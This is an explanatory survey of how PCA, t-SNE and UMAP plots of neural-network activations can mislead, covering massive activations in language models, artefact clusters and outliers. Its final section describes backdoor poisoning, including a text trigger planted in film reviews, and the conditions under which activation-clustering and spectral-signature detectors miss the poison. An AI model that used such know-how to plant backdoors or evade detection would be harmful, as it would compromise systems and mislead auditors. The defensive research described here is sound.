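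Later support comes mostly from the same group. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for around 5%. The most relevant outside evidence it cites is a 2024 study by Fel and colleagues of ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. That study also found that networks learn simpler features earlier, but the simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions as well. Variance and importance may therefore be better aligned in a realistic network than in experiments designed to make two features equally important. The small networks show that a feature's share of the variance can differ from its importance, but it is less clear how large the difference is in practice.

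### A few outsized numbers in language models

Language models have a cruder version of the problem. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose activations have 768 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word). They measured how much each number contributes to cosine similarity, the standard measure of how closely two activations point in the same direction. In the later layers, one to five numbers accounted for most of the similarity. In two layers of XLNet, a single number contributed over 99%. When they removed one number from BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones.

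These "rogue dimensions" have unusually large averages and variances. PCA subtracts the averages, but the large variances still show up in the leading components. Yet the rogue dimensions didn't seem to do much. They responded mainly to full stops and to the first token of the text, and setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions.

That last finding has not held up well for newer models. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found between 4 and 38 last-layer dimensions in each of eight models that had extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Zeroing the 38 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.9% to 32.2%, while zeroing equally many random dimensions never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. OPT and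 Gemma were the only models barely affected by zeroing their outlier dimensions. In most of the models, these dimensions push predictions towards very common words such as "the". However, this definition of an outlier dimension differs from Timkey and van Schijndel's, and a dimension that is always large need not vary much. Zeroing it also removes its constant part, which PCA ignores.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. They trace this to "massive activations", enormous values that occur in a few dimensions at a few tokens. Training creates them. In the small model Pythia-160M, the first component's share rose from 5% at the input to 93% a few layers in, then fell to 6% after the final normalisation step. In untrained copies of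 the model, it never rose much above 5%.

The component with 97% of the variance is informative in one sense, because the models' prediction error went up, in some cases enormously, when Delisle and Tan fixed it at its average value. But when they fixed it at its average *for each position in the text*, several models worked about as well as before.

| Model | Variance in first component | The same, leaving out the first token | Prediction error, unedited | First component fixed at its average | Fixed at its average for each position |
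|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

GPT-2 and Llama depend on this component being very large at the first token, but its value otherwise makes almost no difference. A plot of it would show one or a few dots very far from a dense cluster of all the others. The component also reveals little about the text. In GPT-2, it predicted essentially none of the variation in how common each token is, whereas the full activation predicted 94% of it. These findings correct Timkey and van Schijndel by showing that the outsized directions can be vital to the model, but their warning about similarity measures still holds and applies at least as strongly to PCA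 plots.

A simple precaution is to leave out the first token. The second numeric column shows that this works very well for GPT-2 and Llama but hardly at all for Pythia and Qwen, where massive activations evidently occur at other positions. A more general precaution is to leave out any activation of extreme length. In a related model, Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations longer than five times the median, and the first component's share of the variance at one layer fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Those few activations would have dominated a PCA plot of all the tokens at that layer.

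This might explain why some PCA plots of language models show structure clearly. Wong and colleagues, for example, recorded activations only at the answer options of a multiple-choice question, which leaves out the first token. It might also explain an apparent disagreement over Llama. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that models with huge mid-layer values need only one or two components to explain 50% to 90% of the variance, but it lists Llama-3-8B among those that need hundreds. Delisle and Tan's figure of 97% for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B depends entirely on including the first token.

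### Waves that are not in the data

PCA can also produce structure that isn't in the data, chiefly when the points come in an order. Researchers have long used it on ordered data. In 1991, for example, Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the internal states of a small recurrent network to follow their path as the network processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

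Consider a path with no pattern at all. Start with 512 numbers, and at each of 1,000 steps add an independent random amount to every one of them. Then run PCA on the 1,000 positions. The coordinates of the path on each component are an eigenvector of the table of inner products between steps. For a centred random walk in many dimensions, the inverse of that table is, to a good approximation and up to a constant factor, the operation that subtracts from each value the average of its two neighbours. A wave goes through this operation with its shape intact and only its height changed, so the eigenvectors are waves. On component $k$, the path at step $t$ of $n$ follows

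$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{with a share of the variance of about } \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

That gives 61% of the variance for the first component and 15% for the second, or 76% together. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the two components trace a parabola, so the random drift appears as a smooth arch. The arch correctly shows which steps came early and which came late, but the path's apparent reversal along the second axis is an artefact.

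In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) seriously considered whether a pattern in their own PCA plot might be an artifact. They had trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds a nucleus together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The network learns a vector for each number, and these vectors formed a spiral in the plot. Proton numbers run in order from 1 to 118, and a spiral in ordered data like this might mean nothing. Citing a 2023 paper by Shinn, they describe how "phantom oscillations" can come from noise, from smooth change over time or space, or from small shifts between observations. These oscillations can be recognized because each component has its own frequency, and the slower waves account for more of the variance.

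The first test set all but the first $k$ components at a given layer to zero, converted the result back to a full activation and ran the rest of the network on it. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the accuracy. This shows that the leading components matter for accuracy, but not that the spiral does, since components that only encoded an ordering from small to large might have passed the same test.

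The second test compared the shapes with what noise would produce. The plot had a regular periodicity and a split between even and odd numbers. The split is more convincing because smooth drift places 20 next to 21 and cannot separate them while keeping 20 close to 22. However, the comparison was by eye. A stricter test would run PCA on random walks of the same length and count how often their plots show equally clear patterns.

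Kitouni and colleagues also fitted a mathematical helix to the spiral and altered it to see how the predictions changed. Stretching the helix along its axis shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. This test gives better evidence than the other two because it alters the shape itself.

### What the usual remedies cost

*Standardising* divides each recorded number by its own standard deviation. It works on outsized dimensions because those are individual numbers in the activation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections on similarity scores, not plots, and standardising was the most successful. It brought the models' word similarities closer to human judgements in almost every layer. But it only helps if the troublesome directions align with individual recorded numbers. If brightness and sharpness are each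 spread over all 512 numbers, every number has a similar standard deviation, and standardising changes very little. It also magnifies any nearly constant number, so that its noise counts as much as everything else.

*Whitening* goes further and divides each principal component by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of exactly 1, so PCA can no longer rank them. A plot of two components out of 512 shows 0.4% of the variance, and the choice of those two is arbitrary. Whitening is therefore useful only before a method that works with distances, such as t-SNE, where it can help a lot or do harm. In the three-direction example, the average squared distance between two points is 328.1 if they belong to the same class and 332.1 if they don't, a difference of 1.2%. After whitening, the averages are 4.1 and 7.9, and the classes are easy to tell apart. Adding 509 directions of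 faint noise barely changes the distances before whitening. After whitening, each noise direction counts as much as brightness, so the averages become 1,022 and 1,026 and the difference shrinks to 0.4%, less than the original 1.2%.

A common compromise is to add a small constant to each variance before dividing, which limits how much the division amplifies the lowest-variance directions. Delisle and Tan whitened activations this way before training sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a small set of learned directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder failed to rebuild 20% of the variance outside the first component, down from 32%. Reconstruction hardly improved in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and got slightly worse in Gemma-2-2B.

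The third option is to skip the leading components and plot later ones, which is reasonable when the first component is known to hold little besides token position. It is hard to know how many to skip. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top seven, following a published rule of thumb, and this generally helped, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. For RoBERTa, removing just one worked better. Skipping also discards whatever the leading components held, which in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network was nearly everything about class. Another problem is that 512 components make 130,816 possible pairs of axes, and somebody who looks through enough of them will find a striking pattern by chance. A pair chosen because it shows such a pattern therefore needs a second plot, on the same axes, of activations that weren't used to choose the pair.

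## Can t-SNE and UMAP invent clusters or hide real ones?

t-SNE and UMAP can both invent clusters and hide real ones. They can find groups that PCA misses, but they rescale distances separately around each point, which loses information about how far apart points were. A t-SNE plot can show two tight, well-separated clumps when points in different groups are almost as close in the original data as points in the same group. It can also place a remote outlier at the edge of a clump, and adding a single point to the data can make two real clusters disappear from the plot.

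Bergam and colleagues proved versions of all three in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their theorems are about stationary plots, in which the gradient of t-SNE's objective is zero, so the program would stop moving the dots. A finished t-SNE plot is approximately stationary. The theorems also let the data have as many dimensions as needed, which is at most $n-1$ for $n$ points.

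### A constant that cancels

Most of the results follow from one property of the neighbour lottery. Suppose the same constant $C$ is added to the squared distance between every pair of activations. The weight that image $i$ gives to image $j$ becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2 + C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

The extra factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ is the same for every $j$, so it cancels when t-SNE divides by the sum of image $i$'s weights to get probabilities. The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ also stays the same, because its old value still gives those probabilities the chosen perplexity. The layout depends only on the probabilities, so the possible plots are identical.

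Suppose a point has two neighbours, at squared distances 1 and 4, and $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$. Their weights are $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-4}$, so the nearer neighbour gets 95.3% of the probability and the farther one 4.7%. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes these two to 1,001 and 1,004. Both weights become vanishingly small, but the first is still $e^3 \approx 20$ times the second, so the split stays the same. The farther neighbour was twice as far away as the nearer one and is now only 0.15% farther (31.69 versus 31.64), but t-SNE produces the same plot.

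We can construct such data by giving each point its own extra axis, on which it has the coordinate $\sqrt{C/2}$ and all other points have zero. Any two points then differ on two of these axes, and each adds $C/2$ to their squared distance. Real activations get close to this when they contain independent noise in many directions, since the noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

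Ignoring the constant can help with high-dimensional data, where distances are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues credit Lee and Verleysen, who studied the property for this purpose in 2011. In one of their own tests, Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clouds (bell-curve scatter around two centres) in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as the dimension rose, but the t-SNE plot looked much the same throughout. Ignoring the constant therefore helped t-SNE show two clusters that were really there.

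### Weak clusters that look strong

Bergam and colleagues measure how strong a clustering is with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the dataset's score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart, and 0 means no separation. If every distance within a cluster is 1 and every distance between clusters is 2, the score is 0.5. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance reduces the score to 0.0015.

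Their first theorem generalises this. For any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points each, and any fraction of its silhouette score, however small, there is another dataset with exactly that fraction of the score and the same stationary t-SNE plots at every perplexity. To prove it, they shrink the original distances while adding a growing constant, and t-SNE ignores both changes. As the distances approach equality, the score falls continuously towards zero, so it takes every value in between. For two clusters of equal size, they also give a plot with a perfect score of 1 that is the best possible t-SNE plot for a series of datasets whose scores take every value between 0 and 1.

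They tried the construction on measurements of 2,638 blood cells with 50 numbers per cell. The "impostor" dataset had far weaker clusters than the original, but its t-SNE plot was hard to tell apart from the original's. The impostor still kept the rank order of the distances, so every cell had the same nearest neighbours in the same order.

Such a plot correctly shows that the impostor's groups exist, but it misleads anyone who reads the white space between the clumps as a measure of separation. A linear probe could separate the groups whenever it could separate the originals, because the impostor keeps the original coordinates alongside the private axes. The theorem doesn't establish how often real data resembles an impostor, although the Gaussian clouds suggest that ordinary noise is enough to come close.

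PCA has the same weakness, but readers can detect it from the share of variance explained, and t-SNE has no comparable number. Adding $C$ to the squared distances adds $C/2$ to each of the $n-1$ eigenvalues of the table of inner products between points and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. A PCA plot of the impostor would therefore look like the original with its axes stretched. As $C$ grows, however, the share of variance explained by the two plotted axes would fall towards $2/(n-1)$, which is 0.08% for 2,638 cells.

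Running PCA before t-SNE, as van der Maaten and Hinton did, breaks the exact invariance because PCA discards most of the added directions, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Using 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots but very different silhouette scores.

### Nearly equal distances, very different plots

Adding a large enough constant to every squared distance makes the points in any dataset almost equally far apart. Every plot that t-SNE can produce is therefore also a plot of some nearly equidistant set of points. Bergam and colleagues use this to prove a second theorem. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce for $n$ points at a given perplexity, and any tolerance, such as 1%, there are two datasets, one for each plot, whose squared distances agree to within that tolerance.

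To demonstrate it, they took 200 equidistant points and changed the distances by no more than about 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced strikingly different plots. In another example, the plot showed two obvious clusters even though all the distances in the data were nearly uniform.

They designed these changes to produce particular pictures, and the theorem doesn't imply that random changes of the same size would produce clean clusters. The more practical concern is that the clusters' positions relative to each other may mean very little, as in a PCA plot of a collapsed classifier.

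### One point that hides two clusters

t-SNE can also hide clusters that are there. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. They then added one point at the mean of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. The same thing happened with 1,000 and with 5,000 points. A PCA plot barely changed, apart from one extra dot in the middle.

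They call the added point a "poison point", but it is unrelated to data poisoning because it disturbs the plot and no network trains on it.

The mean has this effect because, in high dimensions, it is closer to the points than they are to one another. If $n$ points are all 1 apart, the squared distance from each to their mean is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2n}$, so the mean is only about 0.71 away for large $n$. The added point becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point and takes a large share of each one's neighbour probability. This leaves less probability for the other points in its real cluster, so t-SNE pulls them together less strongly. The added point's share is larger at lower perplexity.

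Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE at a perplexity of 1 can give the same plots for clustered and unclustered data. In their unclustered dataset, all squared distances are 1. In the clustered one, squared distances are 1 within each of two clusters and 3 between them, which gives a silhouette score of 0.42. They then add a point at the mean of each dataset. This point becomes the nearest neighbour of every other point, though in the clustered dataset its squared distance is smaller by only $\frac{1}{2n}$. At a perplexity of 1, each original point assigns all its neighbour probability to the added point, so the neighbour probabilities are the same in both datasets. The two datasets therefore have the same stationary plots, meaning those where the gradient of t-SNE's loss is zero.

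A perplexity of 1 is not a sensible setting, so the experiments at ordinary settings matter more. One of them used activations from the language model RoBERTa for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, with a vector of 1,024 numbers for each article. Bergam and colleagues added 220 points between the topics, each an average of a cluster centre and ten random articles. This could halve the silhouette score of the articles in the t-SNE plot. But 220 points is about 10% of the dataset, whereas a single point was enough to disrupt the Gaussian clouds, so real activations are probably harder to disrupt.

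### Outliers drawn among the other points

When Bergam and colleagues instead added 1,100 far-away outliers to the same articles, the topics stayed as clear as before, and t-SNE drew the outliers as part of the existing structure.

To measure this, they define an outlier number, which is the width of the widest empty strip separating one point from all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if their diameter is smaller than 1). They prove that no stationary t-SNE plot of a large dataset has an outlier number above about 3.27, whatever the data or perplexity. The cause is again that each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, however remote the point is. After averaging, even a very remote point therefore keeps a total of at least $1/(2n)$. In the plot, its total falls as its dot moves away from the rest, so if the dot is too far out, attraction exceeds repulsion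 and pulls it back.

The theorem alone is not much of a worry, because an outlier more than three diameters away would still be obvious. In the experiments, however, the outlier number in t-SNE plots was seldom above 0.2 and sometimes zero, which means the outlier sat among the other dots. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, although each was an outlier in the original data. PCA kept most of the frauds separate from the other records.

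PCA did better in these tests because the outliers were far enough away, in the right directions, to affect the leading components. Kamoi and Kobayashi's anomalies stood out mainly in the minor components. A large group of extreme outliers causes a different problem for PCA. When Bergam and colleagues added 100 extreme outliers to two Gaussian clouds, the outliers dominated the plot.

### How UMAP differs

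UMAP subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour, so adding a constant to all the unsquared distances has no effect. Adding a constant to the squared distances has a small effect. Suppose a point has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3. The second and third are farther away than the first by 1 and 2, a ratio of 2. After adding 1,000 to the squared distances, they are farther away by 0.047 and 0.126, a ratio of 2.7. UMAP's bandwidth compensates for the smaller differences but not for the changed ratio. This fits Bergam and colleagues' finding that when they gave UMAP the blood cells and the impostor, the clusters looked much the same but moved to different places.

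UMAP was as unstable as t-SNE on the 200 nearly equidistant points. A single point at the mean disrupted UMAP less than t-SNE, but several such points could still change the shapes of the clusters considerably.

UMAP handled outliers worse than t-SNE. t-SNE mostly left them at the edge of a clump, but UMAP tended to put them deep inside one, which could make the clusters less clear. This is likely because UMAP gives even a remote outlier one link of full weight, to its nearest neighbour. These findings come from preliminary experiments, and Bergam and colleagues prove nothing about UMAP.

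### A continuous band in pieces

UMAP may also break up activations that vary continuously. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues studied DeepRx, a network that decodes radio signals, in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025). They summarised the network's activations for 40,000 simulated signals and looked for groups with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions and leaves scattered points ungrouped.

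At one intermediate layer, HDBSCAN found eight clusters, one of which held 33,063 of the 40,000 signals. After UMAP reduced the same data to five dimensions, HDBSCAN found 1,014 clusters. At the output block, it found 139 clusters without UMAP and 1,176 with it. The 139 clusters made some physical sense because they lay at the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise ratio (signal strength relative to noise). The 1,176 clusters had no clear physical interpretation.

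Tuononen and colleagues suspect that UMAP "tears" the data. A continuous region can have sparse spots by chance. Few neighbour links cross these spots, and the repulsion between unlinked points can widen them into gaps.

The evidence is indirect. They inferred the tearing from the number of clusters, and UMAP could have brought out fine structure that HDBSCAN missed in the original space, though the clusters' lack of physical meaning makes that less likely. Their two-dimensional UMAP plots of the same network looked fairly sensible, with a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio, so the large-scale structure may be right even if the small clumps within it are not.

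### What no flat plot can do

Some errors would remain even with a perfect algorithm, because two dimensions don't have enough room. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, asked how many dimensions it takes just to keep neighbours close and everyone else farther away. They represent the data as a graph with a link between each pair of neighbours. A plot preserves the graph if there is some radius $r$ such that

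$$\text{linked points are closer than } r, \qquad \text{unlinked points are at least } \alpha r \text{ apart.}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a reader who knew $r$ could recover every link from the plot. A smaller $\alpha$ allows some unlinked points to be closer together than some linked ones.

The difficulty is clear in a star-shaped graph, where one point is a neighbour of many others that are not neighbours of each other. With $\alpha = 1$, those others must all lie within $r$ of the centre but at least $r$ from one another. Any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, so a flat plot has room for only five. Adding a sixth makes at least one relationship wrong. The poison point creates an extreme star because it is the nearest neighbour of hundreds of points.

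Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost every graph, the required number of dimensions grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so no fixed number is enough. "Almost every" means all but a fraction $2^{-n/5}$ of the graphs on $n$ points, for $n$ above 82. The result holds for any kind of space, including curved ones, if dimension is defined by how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball. The bound grows slowly, and for 10,000 points and $\alpha = 1$ it is only 1.9, less than the 3 dimensions a flat plane has by this definition. For ordinary Euclidean space, they prove a much stronger bound of $n/15 - 1/4$, or about 666 dimensions for 10,000 points.

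These numbers are less damaging to scatter plots than they appear, because they are calculated over all possible graphs, with each counted equally. A typical graph links each point to about half of the others, with no pattern. The graph that UMAP builds from activations has perhaps 15 links per point, and two neighbours of the same point are often neighbours themselves, which makes it much easier to draw. Snoeck and colleagues also cover sparser graphs in which every point has the same number of links. Most of these also need more dimensions as the data grows, but in Euclidean space the number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

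The required dimension still usually grows with the logarithm of $n$ in random graphs with more links within clusters than between them, even when the clusters are pronounced. A plot can show these clusters correctly but still give points the wrong neighbours within them.

### One dot for two neighbourhoods

An input can also resemble two groups that are far from each other, but a plot gives it only one dot, which can't be near both. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *When One Point Is Not Enough*, call such an input ambiguous and compare it to the word "jaguar", which belongs with both cats and cars.

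One experiment used UMAP to plot an image classifier's activations for 5,000 images, with 512 numbers per image. The classifier had been trained to 93% accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. In the graph that UMAP built before laying out the plot, one image of a 1, which the network had misclassified as a 7, had links to both sevens and ones. In the plot, it appeared only among the sevens, so someone investigating the mistake would probably conclude that the network had represented it as a clear 7.

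To remedy this, they draw such a point more than once. They first randomly remove links that contribute little to the graph's overall connections. Then they check whether removing a point would split the region within two links of it into separate parts. If it would, each part with a strong enough connection to the point gets its own copy of it. The misread image then appears twice, once among the sevens and once among the ones.

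This corrects how the plot shows individual ambiguous inputs, which matter a lot to anyone studying a classifier's mistakes. It doesn't correct distances between clusters or restore outliers. The number of points that count as ambiguous depends on the settings. With more neighbours per point, the graph has more alternative routes, and the method usually splits fewer points.

Whether a point is ambiguous also depends on how distance is measured. In a plot made from the pixels of handwritten digits, the method split an 8 between a group of eights and a group of ones. People wouldn't usually confuse an 8 with a 1, but the difference in pixels was small. Similarly, a split in a plot of activations shows which inputs the layer places close together, whether or not they look similar to us.

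### Guarantees and repairs

The case for t-SNE rests partly on older proofs, by Linderman and Steinerberger and by Arora, Hu and Kothari, that it separates clusters that are compact and far enough apart. According to *EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025), the second proof requires all distances within a cluster to be close to some common value and all distances between clusters to be much larger. With suitable settings, t-SNE then draws the clusters correctly. A strongly collapsed classifier comes close to meeting these conditions, so its classes are among the easiest structures for t-SNE to show.

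The guarantee doesn't cover clusters that are long, curved or close together. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhirong Yang, Yuwei Chen and Jukka Corander, who found real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE did not show faithfully even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets didn't meet the guarantee's conditions. The guarantee also only helps someone who knows the data predict the plot. A reader has only the plot and, because of the impostors, can't infer from it how strong the clusters in the data were.

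*Better starting positions*, such as those from a PCA plot instead of a random blob, make t-SNE results easier to reproduce and give the clusters an initial arrangement that reflects the largest differences in the data. They can't expose an impostor, because the original and the impostor have the same stationary plots whatever the starting point. The two also have the same PCA directions, so their starting positions would look alike. Better starting positions also don't remove the limit on outliers, which applies to every stationary plot.

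EmbedOR, the method that Saidi and colleagues propose, changes the distances before the layout begins. It builds a graph of nearest neighbours and calculates a curvature for each link. The curvature is 1 minus the average number of steps it takes to move one end's neighbours onto the other end's along the graph. If both ends have the same neighbours, no movement is necessary and the curvature is 1. If the link is the only bridge between two otherwise separate groups, each move takes three steps and the curvature is −2.

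EmbedOR then lengthens the bridges. It leaves a link's relative length unchanged at a curvature of 1, doubles it at 0, and increases it without limit as the curvature approaches −2. The new distance between two points is the length of the shortest route through the graph. Routes inside a continuous region stay short because they can avoid bridges, but a route between two clusters gets longer because it has to cross one.

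Saidi and colleagues prove that EmbedOR's distances keep separate surfaces apart with high probability when the data is spread evenly over them, even if noise adds some false links between the surfaces. Two points on the same surface are never farther apart than the shortest path along it, while points on different surfaces are at least a minimum distance apart, which the user can raise with a setting called $p$. This extends the older guarantee to many clusters that are neither round nor far apart. In their experiments, EmbedOR was also much less likely than t-SNE or UMAP to break up continuous, dense regions. Its distances can be added to an existing plot to mark gaps that are probably artefacts.

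EmbedOR does not solve the problem of exaggerated clusters. Curvature depends only on which points are neighbours, and adding a constant to the squared distances does not change that, so an impostor dataset's links would have the same curvatures as the original's. The user also sets how strongly to push clusters apart, through $p$, so the size of a gap in an EmbedOR plot partly reflects that setting.

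## Do plots reveal poisoned training data?

In the standard backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker takes training images from other classes, adds a trigger to them and changes their labels to a target class. For example, a dog with a small yellow square in the corner might be labelled "truck". If a plot of the trained network's activations is coloured by label, that dog has the same colour as the trucks, so an auditor has to check whether each class's dots form one group or two.

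Poisoned images sometimes form a second group, clear enough for a program to find nearly all of them. But poisoned data can be almost perfectly separated in the full activations and still not stand out in a PCA plot of one class, mainly when there is little of it.

### Two routes to one label

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) gave the usual reason to expect a split. A poisoned network labels a real truck "truck" because it detects features of trucks, but it gives the dog with the yellow square the same label because it detects features of dogs together with the square. The activations just before the final answer may therefore differ.

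Training also has the opposite effect. Neural collapse draws all images with the same label towards one mean, so it pulls poisoned images, which have the target's label, towards the target's clean images. Either effect can be stronger. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, a measure of the spread within classes was 0.16 for a clean network trained on traffic signs, 1.35 with 5% of the training data poisoned and 5.06 with 20%. On CIFAR-10, poison made no clear difference to this measure, and on CIFAR-100 the final values were 0.89 without poison and 0.88 with 5%.

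### Two detection methods from 2018

Chen and colleagues turned the two-routes idea into a detection method called activation clustering. They train a network on the suspect data, record the last hidden layer's activations for every training input and sort them by label. Then they reduce each label's activations to 10 dimensions and split them with k-means into two clusters. (For the reduction they preferred independent component analysis, a relative of PCA that looks for statistically independent directions.)

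The researchers planted three kinds of backdoor. Handwritten digits with a few inverted pixels in the corner were labeled as the next digit, stop signs with a sticky note were labeled "speed limit", and positive film reviews ending in "travelerthehorse" were labeled "negative". In plots of the first three principal components, each poisoned class shown formed two clusters, while the untouched class of positive reviews formed one. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the poisoned images were much easier to separate in the network's representations. The method made no mistakes on the signs and reviews.

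However, k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried several ways to tell a poisoned split from an ordinary one. One was relative cluster size, since poison usually makes up a small part of a class, while clean classes split no more unevenly than 70/30. Another was the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, roughly what people look for in a plot. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned classes between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlap. A class of warning signs scored 0.09 with and without poison, even though k-means had separated the poison perfectly.

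In the best check, Chen and colleagues retrained the network without one of the clusters and used the new network to classify the removed inputs, so the result didn't depend on how the clusters looked. The new network put 90% to 98% of the digits from poisoned clusters back in their original class, while most inputs from clean clusters kept their label.

Tran, Li and Madry introduced the other method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). It also takes one label at a time. It centres the activations, finds the direction along which they vary most, and scores each image by its squared coordinate in that direction. This direction is the first axis of a PCA plot of the class, so the method flags the dots farthest left or right of the centre. The user estimates the maximum number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images, and retrains.

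Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with a small mark (a pixel, an X or an L) as the trigger. In the clean bird class, the two largest singular values, which measure the spread along the first two components, were 1,194 and 1,116, so neither direction dominated. Adding poisoned airplanes raised the first to 1,613 and the second only to 1,207. One round of removal removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main experiments. After retraining, the network put images with the trigger in the target class at most about one percentage point more often than a network trained on clean data did. The method failed on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between images was too large.

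### How much poison it takes to reach the first axis

Spectral signatures can only work if poison affects the first principal component of its class. Suppose a fraction $e$ of the class is poisoned, and the trigger shifts those activations by a distance $s$ in one direction. If the clean mean is at 0 along that direction, the poisoned mean is at $s$ and the mean of the whole class is at $es$. The clean group is then $es$ from the overall mean and the poisoned group is $(1-e)s$ from it, so the shift adds

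$$(1-e)(es)^2 + e\big((1-e)s\big)^2 = e(1-e)s^2$$

to the variance. This is the same quantity that makes any small group hard for PCA to find.

Suppose the variance along the shift is 1 within each group, and the clean class varies most in a direction at right angles to the shift, with a variance of 4. The shift becomes the first axis once the combined variance along it, $1 + e(1-e)s^2$, exceeds 4.

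| Share of the class that is poisoned | Variance along the shift if $s = 6$ | Shift needed to take the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.36 | 17.4 |
| 5% | 2.71 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 4.24 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 6.76 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 10.00 | 3.5 |

At $s = 6$ the two groups hardly overlap. A threshold halfway between them is three standard deviations from each mean and puts about one point in 740 on the wrong side. But with 5% poison, the first axis shows only clean variation and mixes the two groups completely. It starts to separate them only when the poison reaches about 9.2%. The second axis of a scatter plot could still separate the groups at 5% poison, unless a second clean direction has a variance above 2.71.

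Papers often quote poisoned images as a share of the whole training set, but their share of the target class is what matters here. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class. Poisoning 1% of them adds 500 images to the target class, making up 9.1% of that class.

Tran and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When poison made up 5% of the bird class, 57 poisoned airplanes remained after the removal step, but at 10% only seven did. In all four experiments where poisoned images remained at 5%, fewer remained at 10%. The share of poison may not be the whole explanation, because the backdoor in the bird class also worked less often at 5% (74% of the time, against 90% at 10%), and a backdoor that the network has only partly learned probably shifts the activations less.

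### What became of the two methods

More poison can also make detection harder. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both methods on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, using a small network and a white square as the trigger. Clustering caught at least 99.5% of the poison in the X-rays at every poisoning rate, but detection results on CIFAR-10 fell sharply at the highest rate, even though the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

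| Share of all CIFAR-10 images poisoned | Share of the target class | AUROC of spectral signatures | Poison caught by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 93.4 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 81.1 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 54.5 | 0% |

The second column, which follows from the class sizes, explains the failure. When half of the class is poisoned, the poisoned and clean groups are equally far from the overall mean, so a score based on that distance can't separate them. The clustering failed because Tamang had added a rule that a cluster counts as suspicious only if it holds at most 35% of its class. The rule was meant to avoid false alarms on clean classes, but with the class split in half, it suppressed every flag. A plot might have done better than either detector here, because two large, distinct groups are about the easiest thing to see in a PCA plot. Chen and colleagues' retraining check,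 which doesn't depend on cluster size, might also have worked.

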